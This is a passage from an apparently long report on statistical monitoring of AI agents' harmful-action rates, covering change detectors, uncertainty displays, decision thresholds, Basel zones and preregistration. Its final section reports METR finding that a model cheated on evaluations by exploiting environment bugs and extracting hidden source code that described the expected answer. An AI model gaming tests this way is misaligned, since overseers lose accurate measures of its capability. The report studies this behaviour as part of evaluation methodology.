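If the risk is always within the limit, no strategy can make this wealth grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life sets the alarm threshold at 20.

For the invented agent, $\epsilon$ is 5%, and a bet of $\lambda = 0.42$ works best if the true rate is 7%. Each harmful action then multiplies the wealth by 1.40 and each harmless one by 0.979. A day with 28 harmful actions out of 400 multiplies it by

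$$1.40^{28} \times 0.979^{372} \approx 4.5$$

and after two such days the wealth is about 20.3, enough for an alarm. (The calculation uses unrounded factors.) A day with exactly 20 harmful actions reduces the wealth to about a quarter.

With a fixed bet, a long good record delays the alarm. If the same agent spends 30 days at 3% before jumping to 7%, the wealth shrinks so much that the alarm takes about 86 days instead of two. The method allows the gambler to bet less after losing, which limits the delay. CUSUM avoids the delay by never letting its sum of evidence fall below zero. Apart from that, a CUSUM for a rise from 5% to 7% uses the same sum as the logarithm of the wealth under this fixed bet. But CUSUM lacks the lifetime guarantee and will eventually raise a false alarm.

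Timans and colleagues' guarantee needs few assumptions about how the data change, but it applies to each monitored process separately. Twenty safe agents, each with a 5% lifetime limit on the chance of a false alarm, could produce one false alarm on average. The operator's bets must also account for how the tests are built. If ten requests are variants of one scenario, a harmful action on the first makes the chance of one on the second higher than 5%, even for an agent whose overall rate is within the limit. Betting once on each scenario's average avoids this.

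The method also needs a verdict on every case, which is expensive if humans provide it. Recent work tries to use fewer human verdicts. GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* gives an example that tracks a chatbot's weekly rate of hallucinations, or false statements, across 5,000 conversations over 50 weeks. Humans reviewed only 1,000 of the conversations, and the software combines their reviews with automated ratings of the rest. The example compares this approach with calculating a new interval each week, which carries a 5% risk of error each time.

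### A tracker with 75 detectors

AI Stupid Level, a company that tests AI models on a fixed schedule, runs a separate Page–Hinkley detector on each model's daily results in coding, reasoning and tool use. The company says it takes no money from the developers whose models it tests and pays for most tests from subscriptions, data licences and investment.

The tolerance is one point on a scale of 100. The threshold is 30 points for coding and reasoning and 50 points for tool use, where scores vary more. For tool use, the total must also stay above the threshold for three consecutive daily runs. A detector needs ten daily results before it can signal, and it restarts when the company changes the tests, so that lower scores on a harder test don't count as a decline in the model.

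The company simulated its coding and reasoning rule with known drops, 400 times for each combination of drop size and noise level. The table shows the share of drops the detector caught within 30 days and the median delay.

| Day-to-day standard deviation | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91% (18 days) | 100% (8 days) | 100% (3 days) | none in 44,000 days |
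| 3 points | 88% (15 days) | 100% (7 days) | 100% (3 days) | 1 in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84% (11 days) | 98% (5 days) | 99% (2 days) | 1 in about 180 days |

The company reported these figures itself and its simulation code is private, but the rule and its constants are public, so others can check the figures. Siegmund's approximation, which assumes a known normal level, gives one false alarm in about 7,700 days at a standard deviation of 3 and one in about 170 days at 5, so the company's results are plausible. With 25 models at a standard deviation of 5, one set of detectors would raise a false alarm about once a week.

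The measured standard deviation for a typical model was 2.0 points in reasoning and 3.9 in tool use, although one model reached 7.2 in tool use. AI Stupid Level estimates that the ordinary rule would have raised about two false alarms a month in tool use across all models. The stricter rule reduces this to one every three to four months, but it detects a lasting 3-point decline within 30 days less than half the time.

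AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reports that the company was tracking 25 models with 75 detectors on 8 November 2026, and that no detector had signalled. This is consistent with stable models, but the detectors would probably have missed declines of two points or less.

An earlier edition of the method has a longer record on real data. Over 73 days, its detectors raised seven alerts that no other evidence supported, or one for every 190 days of monitoring a single model. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026) rightly does not call this a false-alarm rate, because some of the alerts may have been real. It also found no confirmed decline in that period, so nobody can calculate how many real declines the detectors would miss.

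The same document reports that in 31,352 hourly scores from 49 models, the standard deviation was 2.80 points within a day but 8.43 points between daily medians. If hourly errors were independent, the medians should vary less than single readings. Much of the variation must therefore come from something that lasts at least a day, such as a change in the tests or in the provider's service. This variation affects any daily tracker, and running more tests on the same day would do little to reduce it.

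The company has a second monitor for sudden collapses, which gives each model two small tasks every hour. It compares the last 6 and the last 24 hours with the previous week and signals if the score has fallen by at least 12 points with p < 0.01. The company inserted a fall from 100 to 50 into replays of past data 22 times, and the monitor detected it every time, with a median delay of four hours. This test did not cover the Page–Hinkley detectors, and a halved score is easy to detect.

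The 12-point requirement matters because the monitor runs so many tests. It makes two comparisons an hour for each of 25 models, or 1,200 a day, and about 12 of those would have p-values below 0.01 by chance alone.

Until 13 September 2026, AI Stupid Level's hourly monitor raised an incident whenever the rolling 24-hour average fell by 10%. It didn't test whether the drop was statistically significant, and it cut off the models' answers too early. AI Stupid Level has retracted all 446 incidents raised under this rule, along with 46 from a related fault that mixed results from the three kinds of test.

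### When the decline starts before the baseline

A change detector needs a period of normal results to compare against, and some failures begin before it has one. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three language models 100-turn conversations that required them to track a changing state, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not become harder. Accuracy was more than 50 percentage points higher when the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the full conversation.

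The models' answers gave little sign of the failure. As accuracy collapsed, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers became more alike, and their reasoning remained almost as coherent as before. Şenol applied five detectors, including CUSUM and Page–Hinkley, to rolling averages of 20 turns. None gave a reliable early warning across models. In the full conversations, most of the decline happened before the detectors had a baseline.

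Şenol also tested them on the conversations with correct summaries, where only planned increases in difficulty lowered accuracy. There the main obstacle was the small amount of data. If accuracy before a change is $p_0$ and falls by $d$ to $p_1$, a single test on a window of $W$ turns from $m$ conversations can detect the fall with 80% power only if

$$d \geq \frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{\sqrt{mW}}$$

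Over 20 turns, with an initial accuracy of 80%, the smallest detectable fall in accuracy is 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 with six and 5 with eighteen. If the operator checks after every turn from 34 to 100 and divides the 5% false-alarm risk among those 67 checks, the smallest detectable falls rise to 38, 15 and 9 points. The planned changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, so a monitor of one conversation had little chance of detecting them. Pooling many conversations helps if they deteriorate at about the same turn.

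The rolling average made matters worse because the monitor waited for a full window of 20 turns and then ignored the next 20 averages, so it could not signal before turn 40. In a later simulation, Şenol applied CUSUM directly to the individual results. When results fell by 30 points at turn 31, CUSUM caught the fall by turn 33 in 45% of cases. It nearly always caught a 50-point fall, while the original monitor caught neither. An operator who adopts CUSUM should apply it to the daily measurements rather than to their rolling averages, because a single bad day would enter a sum of overlapping averages repeatedly.

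### Whether the threshold should change over time

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, argue that a detector's threshold should adapt to the data. They describe a changing threshold as strictly better than any fixed one, but their theorem proves something weaker:

$$\max_{\text{changing thresholds}} \text{accuracy} \;\geq\; \max_{\text{fixed thresholds}} \text{accuracy}$$

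The best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one, because a threshold that is allowed to change can also stay fixed. The theorem compares the thresholds that turn out best in hindsight, which an operator can't know in advance.

When a detector raises an alarm, their practical method runs three copies of the model side by side: one retrained on slightly earlier data, one retrained on current data and one left unchanged. If the unchanged copy performs best over the next few batches, the alarm was probably false and the method raises the detector's threshold. If the copy retrained on earlier data performs best, the alarm came too late and the method lowers the threshold. On a dataset of flight delays, this cut one detector's alarms from 36 to three and raised the model's accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. In some other tests on the same dataset, accuracy fell, in one case from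 55.6% to 52.2%.

Lu and colleagues measure success by the accuracy of a model that retrains after an alarm, so a missed change does not lower the score if retraining would not have helped. With a safety label, however, a missed change can mean people keep using a dangerous system. Their results support adjusting a change detector's sensitivity as its operator gains experience with false alarms, but not changing the 5% limit, which represents how much harm the operator is willing to accept.

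## Showing uncertainty and deciding under it

A safe or unsafe label does not show how close the result was to the limit. Hospital managers use similar labels, usually coloured red, amber and green, and have argued for years about whether the labels help.

### The case against traffic-light labels

In February 2015, a performance report in the Capital Region of Denmark showed the monthly number of a certain kind of incident in mental health care. The target was 10.5, so months with 11 or more incidents had red bars and the rest had green ones. Two of the region's employees redrew the figures as a *control chart*, a line graph with limits that show how far readings normally vary by chance. Every month was within those limits, including the three red ones. Managers who demanded explanations for the red months and celebrated the green ones were therefore reacting to chance variation.

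People also react this way to unlabelled counts. One hospital's chief executive congratulated the head of infection control when monthly cases of a resistant bacterium fell from four to two. When cases rose from two to four a couple of months later, the chief executive wrote again to ask why they had doubled. In a hospital that averages three cases a month, chance alone typically moves the count 1.7 away from that average, so counts of two and four are both ordinary.

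Reacting to chance can also make results worse, as the American statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated with a funnel and a marble. Suppose the invented agent's true rate is 5%, and after every daily test the operator adjusts its filters to cancel that day's whole deviation from 5%. If $e_t$ is the chance error on day $t$, the next measurement is

$$m_{t+1} = 5\% - e_t + e_{t+1}$$

The two errors are independent, so their variances add. The adjustments double the variance of the measurements and raise their standard deviation from 1.09 to 1.54 percentage points. The agent's behaviour now really changes from day to day, because the operator keeps adjusting it.

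Danish managers defended the colours by saying that control charts were too complicated for them and that they only needed to know whether a measure had met its target, so that they could act if it hadn't. The critics replied that factories had taught control charts to unschooled assembly-line workers in the 1920s, and that telling chance from a real change is no harder than telling red from green. A colour also depends on the target. When England relaxed its four-hour target for emergency departments from 98% to 95%, many hospitals' colours improved although nothing had changed for patients.

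A red light is a reasonable way to prompt a reaction to events that should never happen, such as an agent deleting a customer's data, because every case deserves one. The critics went too far in calling the colours useless at best. Control charts also differ from safety labels because, like the change detectors in the previous section, they compare a process with its own past, not with a limit. An operator who wants to know whether the true rate is above 5% has to show the uncertainty around that limit.

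### How rarely hospital boards saw the role of chance

Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues (2017), in *Considering Chance in Quality and Safety Performance Measures*, examined board papers from 30 English hospital trusts, picked at random from 163. They took one set of papers from each trust, dated between May 2013 and April 2014. The papers contained 1,488 charts, of which 589 were about quality and safety.

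Only 88 of those 589 charts, or 15%, showed the role of chance. (The study's abstract gives 6% because it divides by all 1,488 charts, but the researchers checked only the quality and safety charts for this.) Of the 88 charts, 72 had control lines and 16 had error bars. Thirteen of the 30 boards received no such chart. Only six of the charts with control lines stated how far the lines were from the average, so most readers couldn't tell how often results would cross them by chance alone. By contrast, at least 159 charts showed an external target. Board members could usually see more easily whether a result had missed a target than whether chance could explain the miss.

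The study helped prompt a national training programme. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a guide from that programme, replaces traffic lights with icons. A blue icon means the hospital can expect to meet a target consistently, and an orange icon means it can expect to miss the target consistently. A grey icon means that chance variation will lead it to meet the target at some times and miss it at others. The guide points out that a measure with a grey icon would flip between red and green on a traffic-light report.

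Control charts have since become more common, though the training may not be the reason. In *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 16 hospitals to receive the training immediately or later, and 15 took part. The share of quality and safety charts that were control charts or icons rose by 29 percentage points in the hospitals trained immediately and by 30 in those still waiting. After adjustment for starting levels, the estimated difference was 9 points in favour of training, with a 95% interval from −34 to 52. The trial was too small to show whether the training worked, and the waiting hospitals may have learned about control charts elsewhere.

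Traffic-light (red, amber, green) ratings are still in use. In interviews for *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, staff in Australian hospitals complained about red flags that alarmed their boards over chance variation. NHS England's *Using SPC & RAG rating*, a style guide for its data products, recommends control charts where possible, typically once there are at least ten readings.

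### Four ways to show the same result

The table shows four displays of the invented agent's 7-day average, which covers 2,800 requests. The intervals are ordinary 95% confidence intervals. The third label is "undetermined" whenever the interval contains the 5% limit.

| 7-day average | Plain label | Interval | Label with a third option | Probability that the true rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
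| 4.0% | safe | 3.3% to 4.7% | safe | 0.3% |
| 4.6% | safe | 3.8% to 5.4% | undetermined | 16% |
| 5.1% | unsafe | 4.3% to 5.9% | undetermined | 60% |
| 5.8% | unsafe | 4.9% to 6.7% | undetermined | 96% |
| 6.2% | unsafe | 5.3% to 7.1% | unsafe | 99.6% |

With the plain label, 4.6% and 5.1% get different labels even though they differ by little more than one standard error, while 5.1% and 6.2% get the same one. The interval shows how uncertain the estimate is, but readers have to decide for themselves what to do about it.

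The "undetermined" label applies to averages between about 4.25% and 5.87%, where the data can't support a label of "safe" or "unsafe". It also makes the status steadier for an agent exactly at the limit, whose label would flip about 18 times a year instead of 63. But an agent at 4.25% would now flip between "safe" and "undetermined" about 63 times a year. These flips are less alarming than a change straight from "safe" to "unsafe", as long as users don't read "undetermined" as "unsafe".

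The "undetermined" label can also last a long time. If an agent's average stays at 4.8%, the operator needs about 44,000 requests, or 110 days of tests, to exclude 5% from the interval. If the true rate is exactly 5%, no amount of testing will settle the question. An operator who publishes this label therefore has to decide what people may do with an undetermined agent.

The NHS's grey icon looks similar to an "undetermined" label, but it means that a daily label will flip, not that the operator needs more data. It depends on how much individual readings vary, not on how precisely anyone knows their average. An agent with a true rate of 4.6% will have daily measurements between about 1.5% and 7.7%, so its icon stays grey even after years of testing. The icon would be blue only if the true rate were about 2.6% or lower.

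The probability in the last column needs an assumption about what the operator believed before the tests. A *flat prior* treats every true rate as equally likely in advance. With a bell-shaped error, the probability is then

$$P(r > L) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{A_t - L}{SE(A_t)}\right)$$

where $r$ is the true rate, $L$ is the limit and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard errors. For an average of 4.6%, $z$ is $-0.4/0.396$, or about −1, which gives 16%. (An exact calculation for 129 harmful actions in 2,800 requests gives about 18%.)

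Prior knowledge can change this probability considerably. Suppose earlier agents from the same developer had true rates averaging 4%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the operator uses this as the prior, the probability falls from 16% to about 2%. If their average had been 5%, the probability would be about 21%. Two honest analysts can publish different probabilities from the same tests, so the probability is of little use unless the operator also states the prior.

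The interval and the probability include only the errors that the operator has included in the standard error. With the ten-variant test scenarios from the first section, the probability for an average of 4.6% is about 27% instead of 16%. A biased judge would shift every column of the table without widening any interval. All four displays describe the average true rate over the past week, which can differ from today's rate. *Making data count* gives an example in which a 12-month rolling average of staff sickness seemed to worsen for the sixth month in a row, even though sickness had improved significantly that month. Plotting the individual readings beside the average would have shown the improvement.

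### Which displays lead to better decisions

In *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots*, Anell, Hagberg and colleagues (2017) tested how displays affect professionals. They asked 221 decision-makers in Swedish health care to compare hospitals on four measures of cancer care. Some received league tables, which rank the hospitals. Others received *funnel plots*, which show each hospital's result against its number of patients, with control lines that get closer together as the number of patients rises. For each hospital, participants could do nothing, ask for more information or intervene.

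People shown league tables suggested action in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for those shown funnel plots. The funnel-plot group acted more appropriately on average, but it also more often failed to act when it should have. Showing chance variation can therefore cause misses as well as prevent false alarms. For a safety status, a miss may be far worse than a false alarm, so the display that prompts less action is not necessarily better.

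*The Use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017) summarises an earlier trial with hospital board members, which found the same effect on the number of reactions. Each member saw three displays of death rates. Members shown funnel plots called for an average of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 investigations, while members shown league tables called for 0.9, 4.5 and 1.6.

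Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev ran two experiments, one with 170 university students and one with hospital staff. The students compared hospitals on how promptly they saw patients with suspected cancer. Two of the hospitals saw the same percentage of their patients promptly, but one had 201 patients and the other 623, so only the larger hospital's result was outside the control lines. As the researchers expected, participants identified unusual results more accurately with control charts. They were much less able to apply this to harder questions, such as where to go for treatment or whether to start an investigation.

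Intervals are hard to read too. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites studies in which people misinterpreted them, and others in which people drew better conclusions from *quantile dotplots*. These show a distribution as a small number of equally likely dots, so a reader can count dots instead of estimating areas. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared such plots with intervals and other displays in an experiment. Its dotplots had 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance. For the invented agent with an average of 4.6%, three of the 20 dots would be above the limit. Most users would probably find "three in twenty" easier to understand than an interval from 3.8% to 5.4%.

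Reading a probability correctly is only half of the decision, though. In that experiment, participants decided whether to hire a new player for a team. According to *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), a win was worth 3.17, the new player cost 1, and the chance of winning without the player was 50%. Hiring is worthwhile only if the chance $p$ of winning with the player satisfies

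$$3.17\,p - 1 > 3.17 \times 0.5$$

which means that $p$ must be above about 82%. Someone who read a chance of 75% perfectly and thought it high enough to hire would have made the wrong choice. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) cites an argument by Hullman and colleagues that accurate perception of probabilities does not guarantee good decisions, and notes that many studies have tested only perception.

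Showing uncertainty can still help. In the first experiment of *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people decided better when they saw how uncertain an AI's prediction was. That experiment tested individual predictions, not a status that stays on a dashboard for weeks, and no experiment cited here tested safety labels for AI.

An operator who follows thousands of measures also has to decide which to look at first. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a group that checks up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. Threshold alerts produced tens of thousands of warnings daily, and reviewers abandoned them and inspected data by intuition. The group then ranked data points by how far they departed from what reviewers should expect. It reports that reviewers worked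 54 times as efficiently as with alerts, although only a few people used the system. An AI operator could similarly rank agents by the probability that they are over the limit. Ranking them by raw averages would produce a league table and the overreaction that Anell and colleagues found.

### Who has to prove what

An interval that contains the limit doesn't settle whether the agent should be in use. If the operator allows only two labels, they have to count uncertain cases as either safe or unsafe, and that choice determines whether the burden of proof is on showing that an agent is safe or that it is unsafe.

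A *proof-of-danger rule* labels an agent unsafe only if the lower end of its interval is above the limit. The monitoring tool from the first section uses this rule. A *proof-of-safety rule* labels an agent safe only if the upper end of its interval is below the limit. An agent with an average of 5.1% and an interval from 4.3% to 5.9% is safe under the proof-of-danger rule and unsafe under the proof-of-safety rule, though neither label involves a statistical mistake.

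| True rate | Days labelled unsafe, proof of danger | Days labelled unsafe, proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.1% | 81% |
| 5.4% | 14% | almost 100% |

The proof-of-danger rule gives an agent that is over the limit a safe label on 86% of days. The proof-of-safety rule gives an agent that is within the limit an unsafe label on 81% of days. (An operator who checks every day and wants a guarantee for the whole period would need the wider, always-valid bounds described earlier, which make both rules still more one-sided.)

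The two rules also give developers opposite incentives for how much to test. Under the proof-of-danger rule, a one-day test of 400 requests leads to an unsafe label only if the agent takes at least 31 harmful actions, a measured rate of 7.75%. A developer worried about the result can therefore keep the safe label by testing less. Under the proof-of-safety rule, the same test leads to a safe label only if the agent takes 13 or fewer harmful actions, a measured rate of at most 3.25%. A developer with a good agent gains from testing more, because a larger sample narrows the interval.

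AI developers have adopted a form of proof of safety for some of the gravest risks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stricter safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these measures. It applied them as a precaution because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

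Such a decision rests on expert judgement and many kinds of test, not on one interval. But "ruling out" a severe action statistically can take a lot of testing. If the action is acceptable at a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 test requests with no cases to be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit. At 400 requests a day, this takes about 75 days. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing.

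No finite test can completely rule out an ability, so a developer who promises to act whenever it "cannot rule out" a danger has, read literally, promised to act in every case. The promise is usable only if the developer also sets a probability below which it will treat the danger as ruled out.

### When to act on a probability

The size of that probability should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the true rate is above the limit. If the operator acts, for example by withdrawing the agent, and the agent was within the limit, the operator has paid the cost of a false alarm, $C_{FA}$. If the operator does nothing and the agent was over the limit, the result is a miss, which costs $C_M$. The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$ and that of not acting is $p\,C_M$, so acting is cheaper when

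$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_M \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}$$

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should withdraw the agent as soon as the probability that it is unsafe is above 10%. At a 7-day average of 4.6%, that probability is 16%, so the operator should withdraw the agent even though its plain label is "safe". If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 9, the expected loss is 0.84 for withdrawing the agent and 1.44 for waiting.

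The same formula shows the relative harm of false alarms and misses that each earlier rule assumes. Under a flat prior, the probability is above 50% whenever the average is above the limit, so acting on the plain label is right only if a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful. The proof-of-danger rule corresponds to acting at 97.5%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as harmful as a miss. The proof-of-safety rule corresponds to acting at 2.5%, which makes sense only if a miss is 39 times as harmful as a false alarm. Probably few operators who choose a 95% interval out of habit have considered whether they agree with either ratio.

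Under the cost rule, the operator should act at a lower average when there is less data. With a threshold of 10%, the operator acts once the average is above about 4.75% for 30 days of tests, 4.5% for seven days and 3.8% for one day. A fixed limit of 5% doesn't account for this difference. However, the cost rule doesn't make decisions more stable. An agent with a true rate of 4.5% would cross the new action point about 63 times a year. If withdrawing and restoring an agent are also costly, the operator should withdraw it at a higher probability than it restores it, which is another reason for separate limits.

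A weakness of the rule is that it treats every miss as equally bad. When the 7-day average is 4.6% but the true rate is above 5%, the true rate exceeds 5% by only about 0.2 percentage points on average. For an agent with 100,000 requests a day, that is about 200 harmful actions a day above the limit. A true rate of 20% would put it 15,000 above the limit. Withdrawing the agent may be excessive in the first case and much too late in the second. An operator can instead estimate the expected harm, rather than the probability that the rate exceeds the limit, or have milder responses available, such as extra tests or human approval for risky actions, which are worthwhile at lower probabilities.

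### Who sets the costs

Statistics can be used to estimate the probability, but not to decide how much the consequences matter. Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues write that the position of control lines should reflect the financial cost, and the harm to quality and safety, of investigating and of not investigating. They call this a question of judgement that has no statistical answer and varies between measures.

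The person who makes this judgement about an AI system often bears only some of the costs. Suppose that withdrawing the invented agent unnecessarily costs its developer $100,000 in lost sales. Leaving a faulty agent in use costs the developer $100,000 in refunds and reputation, and costs other people $800,000. A developer who counts only its own losses will withdraw the agent once the probability that it is faulty reaches 50%. Counting everyone's losses lowers that threshold to 10%. At an average of 4.6%, the developer could calculate correctly and still keep selling the agent, even though society would be better off if it were withdrawn for the moment.

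This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the cost ratio, but outsiders can also overlook harms. A regulator who gets blame for every accident and no credit for useful products may treat false alarms as harmless, although customers lose a helpful tool when an operator withdraws a safe agent. Some harms, such as deaths, also have no agreed price. People may find it easier to debate the resulting threshold than the costs. A committee that can't agree on the value of a deleted database may still agree that a one-in-five chance of being over the limit is too high.

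Separating the probability estimate from the decision also makes it clearer what people disagree about. Two people who both accept a probability of 16% but disagree about withdrawing the agent must weigh the harm of withdrawing a safe agent against the harm of keeping an unsafe one differently, and more testing may not resolve their disagreement. If one of them thinks the probability is 2%, they disagree about the evidence or the prior, and more testing should help.

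### Basel's green, amber and red zones

Banking supervisors have a traffic-light scheme with published error rates. Banks may use their own models to estimate how much they could lose on their investments in a day, and supervisors use those models to set how much capital a bank must hold. The model's daily estimate should be high enough that the actual loss exceeds it on only 1% of days. A day when the loss exceeds the estimate is called an exception.

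The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of an international standard, sorts models by how many exceptions they have in 250 days. Up to four is green, five to nine is amber (often called yellow), and ten or more is red. Even a perfect model should have two or three exceptions in that time. The next table is derived from probabilities given in the guidance.

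| Share of days with an exception, in truth | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

About 11% of correct models will be amber or red by chance, and 44% of models with twice the permitted rate of exceptions will be green. The Committee rejected a single threshold because none would clear nearly all correct models and also catch nearly all faulty ones.

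A correct model has a 10.8% chance of a false amber or red result. Amber begins at five exceptions, the first number that a correct model stays at or below at least 95% of the time (95.9%). The error rate is higher than the 4.1% this definition might suggest because five exceptions already count as amber. These figures also assume that exceptions are independent, whereas bad days in financial markets tend to come together. Banks must count exceptions in two ways, with and without the effects of trading during the day, and use the higher count, which makes false amber results more likely than the table shows.

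Each colour has a consequence that fits the strength of the evidence. For a green model, the supervisor multiplies the bank's estimated risk by 1.5 to calculate the required capital. The multiplier rises to 1.7 for five exceptions, increases with each further one and reaches 2 for a red model. The 13% increase from 1.5 to 1.7 is roughly enough to correct a model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions, if losses follow a normal distribution. Unlike a bare "undetermined" label, amber also comes with a next step for both sides. Supervisors should encourage the bank to present more information about its model before they take action.

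The scheme is slow, however. If a model has no exceptions on record and its true rate suddenly rises from 1% to 5%, the fifth exception arrives after 100 trading days on average.

It also favours the bank, because the boundaries are based on which results would be surprising for a model that is exactly good enough. By the same criteria, the invented agent's week would be amber from about 159 harmful actions in 2,800 requests (5.7%) and red from about 185 (6.6%). An agent with a true rate of 5.4% would be green in almost three weeks out of four. An operator who believes that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should start responding at about 126 harmful actions.

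## Publishing a status so that it can be checked

The Basel Committee set the boundaries of its zones before seeing any bank's results, so a bank and its supervisor can each work out the bank's zone from the same list of losses. Others can check an AI safety status in this way only if the operator fixes the rule in advance and publishes enough data to recalculate the label.

### Choices to fix before the data arrive

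In the fifteen-day series from the first section, the invented agent's 7-day average was 5.11% on day 8 (unsafe) and 4.64% on day 9 (safe). The table shows how changing one decision at a time would have affected these labels.

| Choice | Alternative decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Leave out a category with 280 requests and 20 harmful actions | 4.88% on day 8, safe |
| Window | Average eight days | 5.00% on day 8, safe |
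| Limit | 5.5% | 5.11% on day 8, safe |
| Missing days | Discard day 8 because the test server was slow | 4.83% from the other six days, safe |
| What counts as failure | Ignore three harmful actions that a filter blocked | 5.00% on day 8, safe |
| Exit rule | Return to safe only below 4% | 4.64% on day 9, still unsafe |

The alternatives are all defensible, so an operator who chooses among them after seeing the data can justify either label. Just six choices with two options each allow 64 different rules.

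Tests of real models are just as sensitive. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports about 60,000 tests on six models, in which changing the format of a question shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. A model that scored 90% on a test for bias when it chose from listed answers could score 99% when it wrote its own. With a limit of 5% bad answers, that model would be labelled unsafe in the first format and safe in the second. The two formats also used different graders, so the gap reflects the whole procedure, not just the wording. Replacing an AI judge with a program that looked for keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

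Gringras registered the main study's plan publicly before running it, a practice Gringras calls "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Some of the questions meant to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, turned out not to test a safety property. Gringras registered new questions in an addendum and kept the old ones as a comparison. Because the original plan was registered, readers can see which decisions came later.

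An operator can prove that a rule hasn't changed by publishing its *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the file that contains the rule. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, hashed its data, scoring program and hypotheses before each test and then ran the test once. Its first scoring rule proved too lenient, so the study reports the first results but doesn't use them as evidence.

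The pass mark needs the same protection. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), which tested rules for stopping a model's reasoning early, set three pass marks in advance and stated that they would not be relaxed. No rule met the strictest one, and the paper reports that as a finding. Its hashes were stored in the project's own files, not with an independent registry. The hash for a safety label needs to be deposited with an outside registry, because an operator who holds the only copy can replace both the hash and the rule.

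### Repeating a test until it passes

A fixed rule doesn't help much if the developer can choose which test to publish. Suppose an agent's true rate is one standard error above the limit, or about 5.4% for the 7-day average. It has a 16% chance of passing a single test. The chance of passing at least one of three independent tests is

$$1-(1-0.159)^3 \approx 40\%$$

and with ten tests it is 82%. A developer who publishes only the week that passed can present this agent as safe without altering any data.

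A daily label offers the same opportunity without extra testing. By the earlier calculation, the label of an agent at 5.4% flips about 40 times a year, so it changes from unsafe to safe about 20 times. A developer who can choose when to announce the result can wait for one of those changes.

Retesting only after a failure also favours the developer. One retest raises this agent's chance of passing from 16% to 29%. The follow-up test suggested earlier for a single bad day also gives a second chance, but the operator fixes that procedure beforehand, makes the second test four times as large and calculates the error rates for the two tests combined.

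If the developer has to publish every test, repeating the test becomes useful. Three weeks of results contain 8,400 requests, and their combined average has a smaller standard error. The agent is now 1.73 standard errors above the limit instead of one, so it passes only about 4% of the time.

Another remedy is to limit the total risk of a false pass. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes this for checking whether AI research agents have found something new. Each audit uses part of a preset error budget once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. Otherwise a developer could stop an audit that was going badly and blame a technical fault.

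Suppose the invented operator allows a 5% risk of ever passing an agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit, and divides that risk equally among three tests. An agent then passes a test only if its average is at most about 4.12%, compared with 4.32% if the operator allots the whole 5% to one test. A good agent with a true rate of 4.2% would pass any one of the stricter tests 42% of the time instead of 63%, so developers have a reason not to reserve more attempts than they need.

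### When the scoring rule matters more than chance

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and in January METR (2026) tried to correct the misreading that it describes how long a model can work alone. In June, METR (2026) reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR scored cheating. The last column compares them with an invented limit of 40 hours.

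| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Position under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given | above |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

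Under the standard rule, the top of the interval is about 3.5 times the estimate. Counting cheating as success instead of failure multiplies the estimate by at least about 24. An operator who published only the first row, with its interval, would therefore leave out the largest source of uncertainty, which is how cheating is scored. Chance also matters a great deal, because the interval for the second row spans almost three orders of magnitude.

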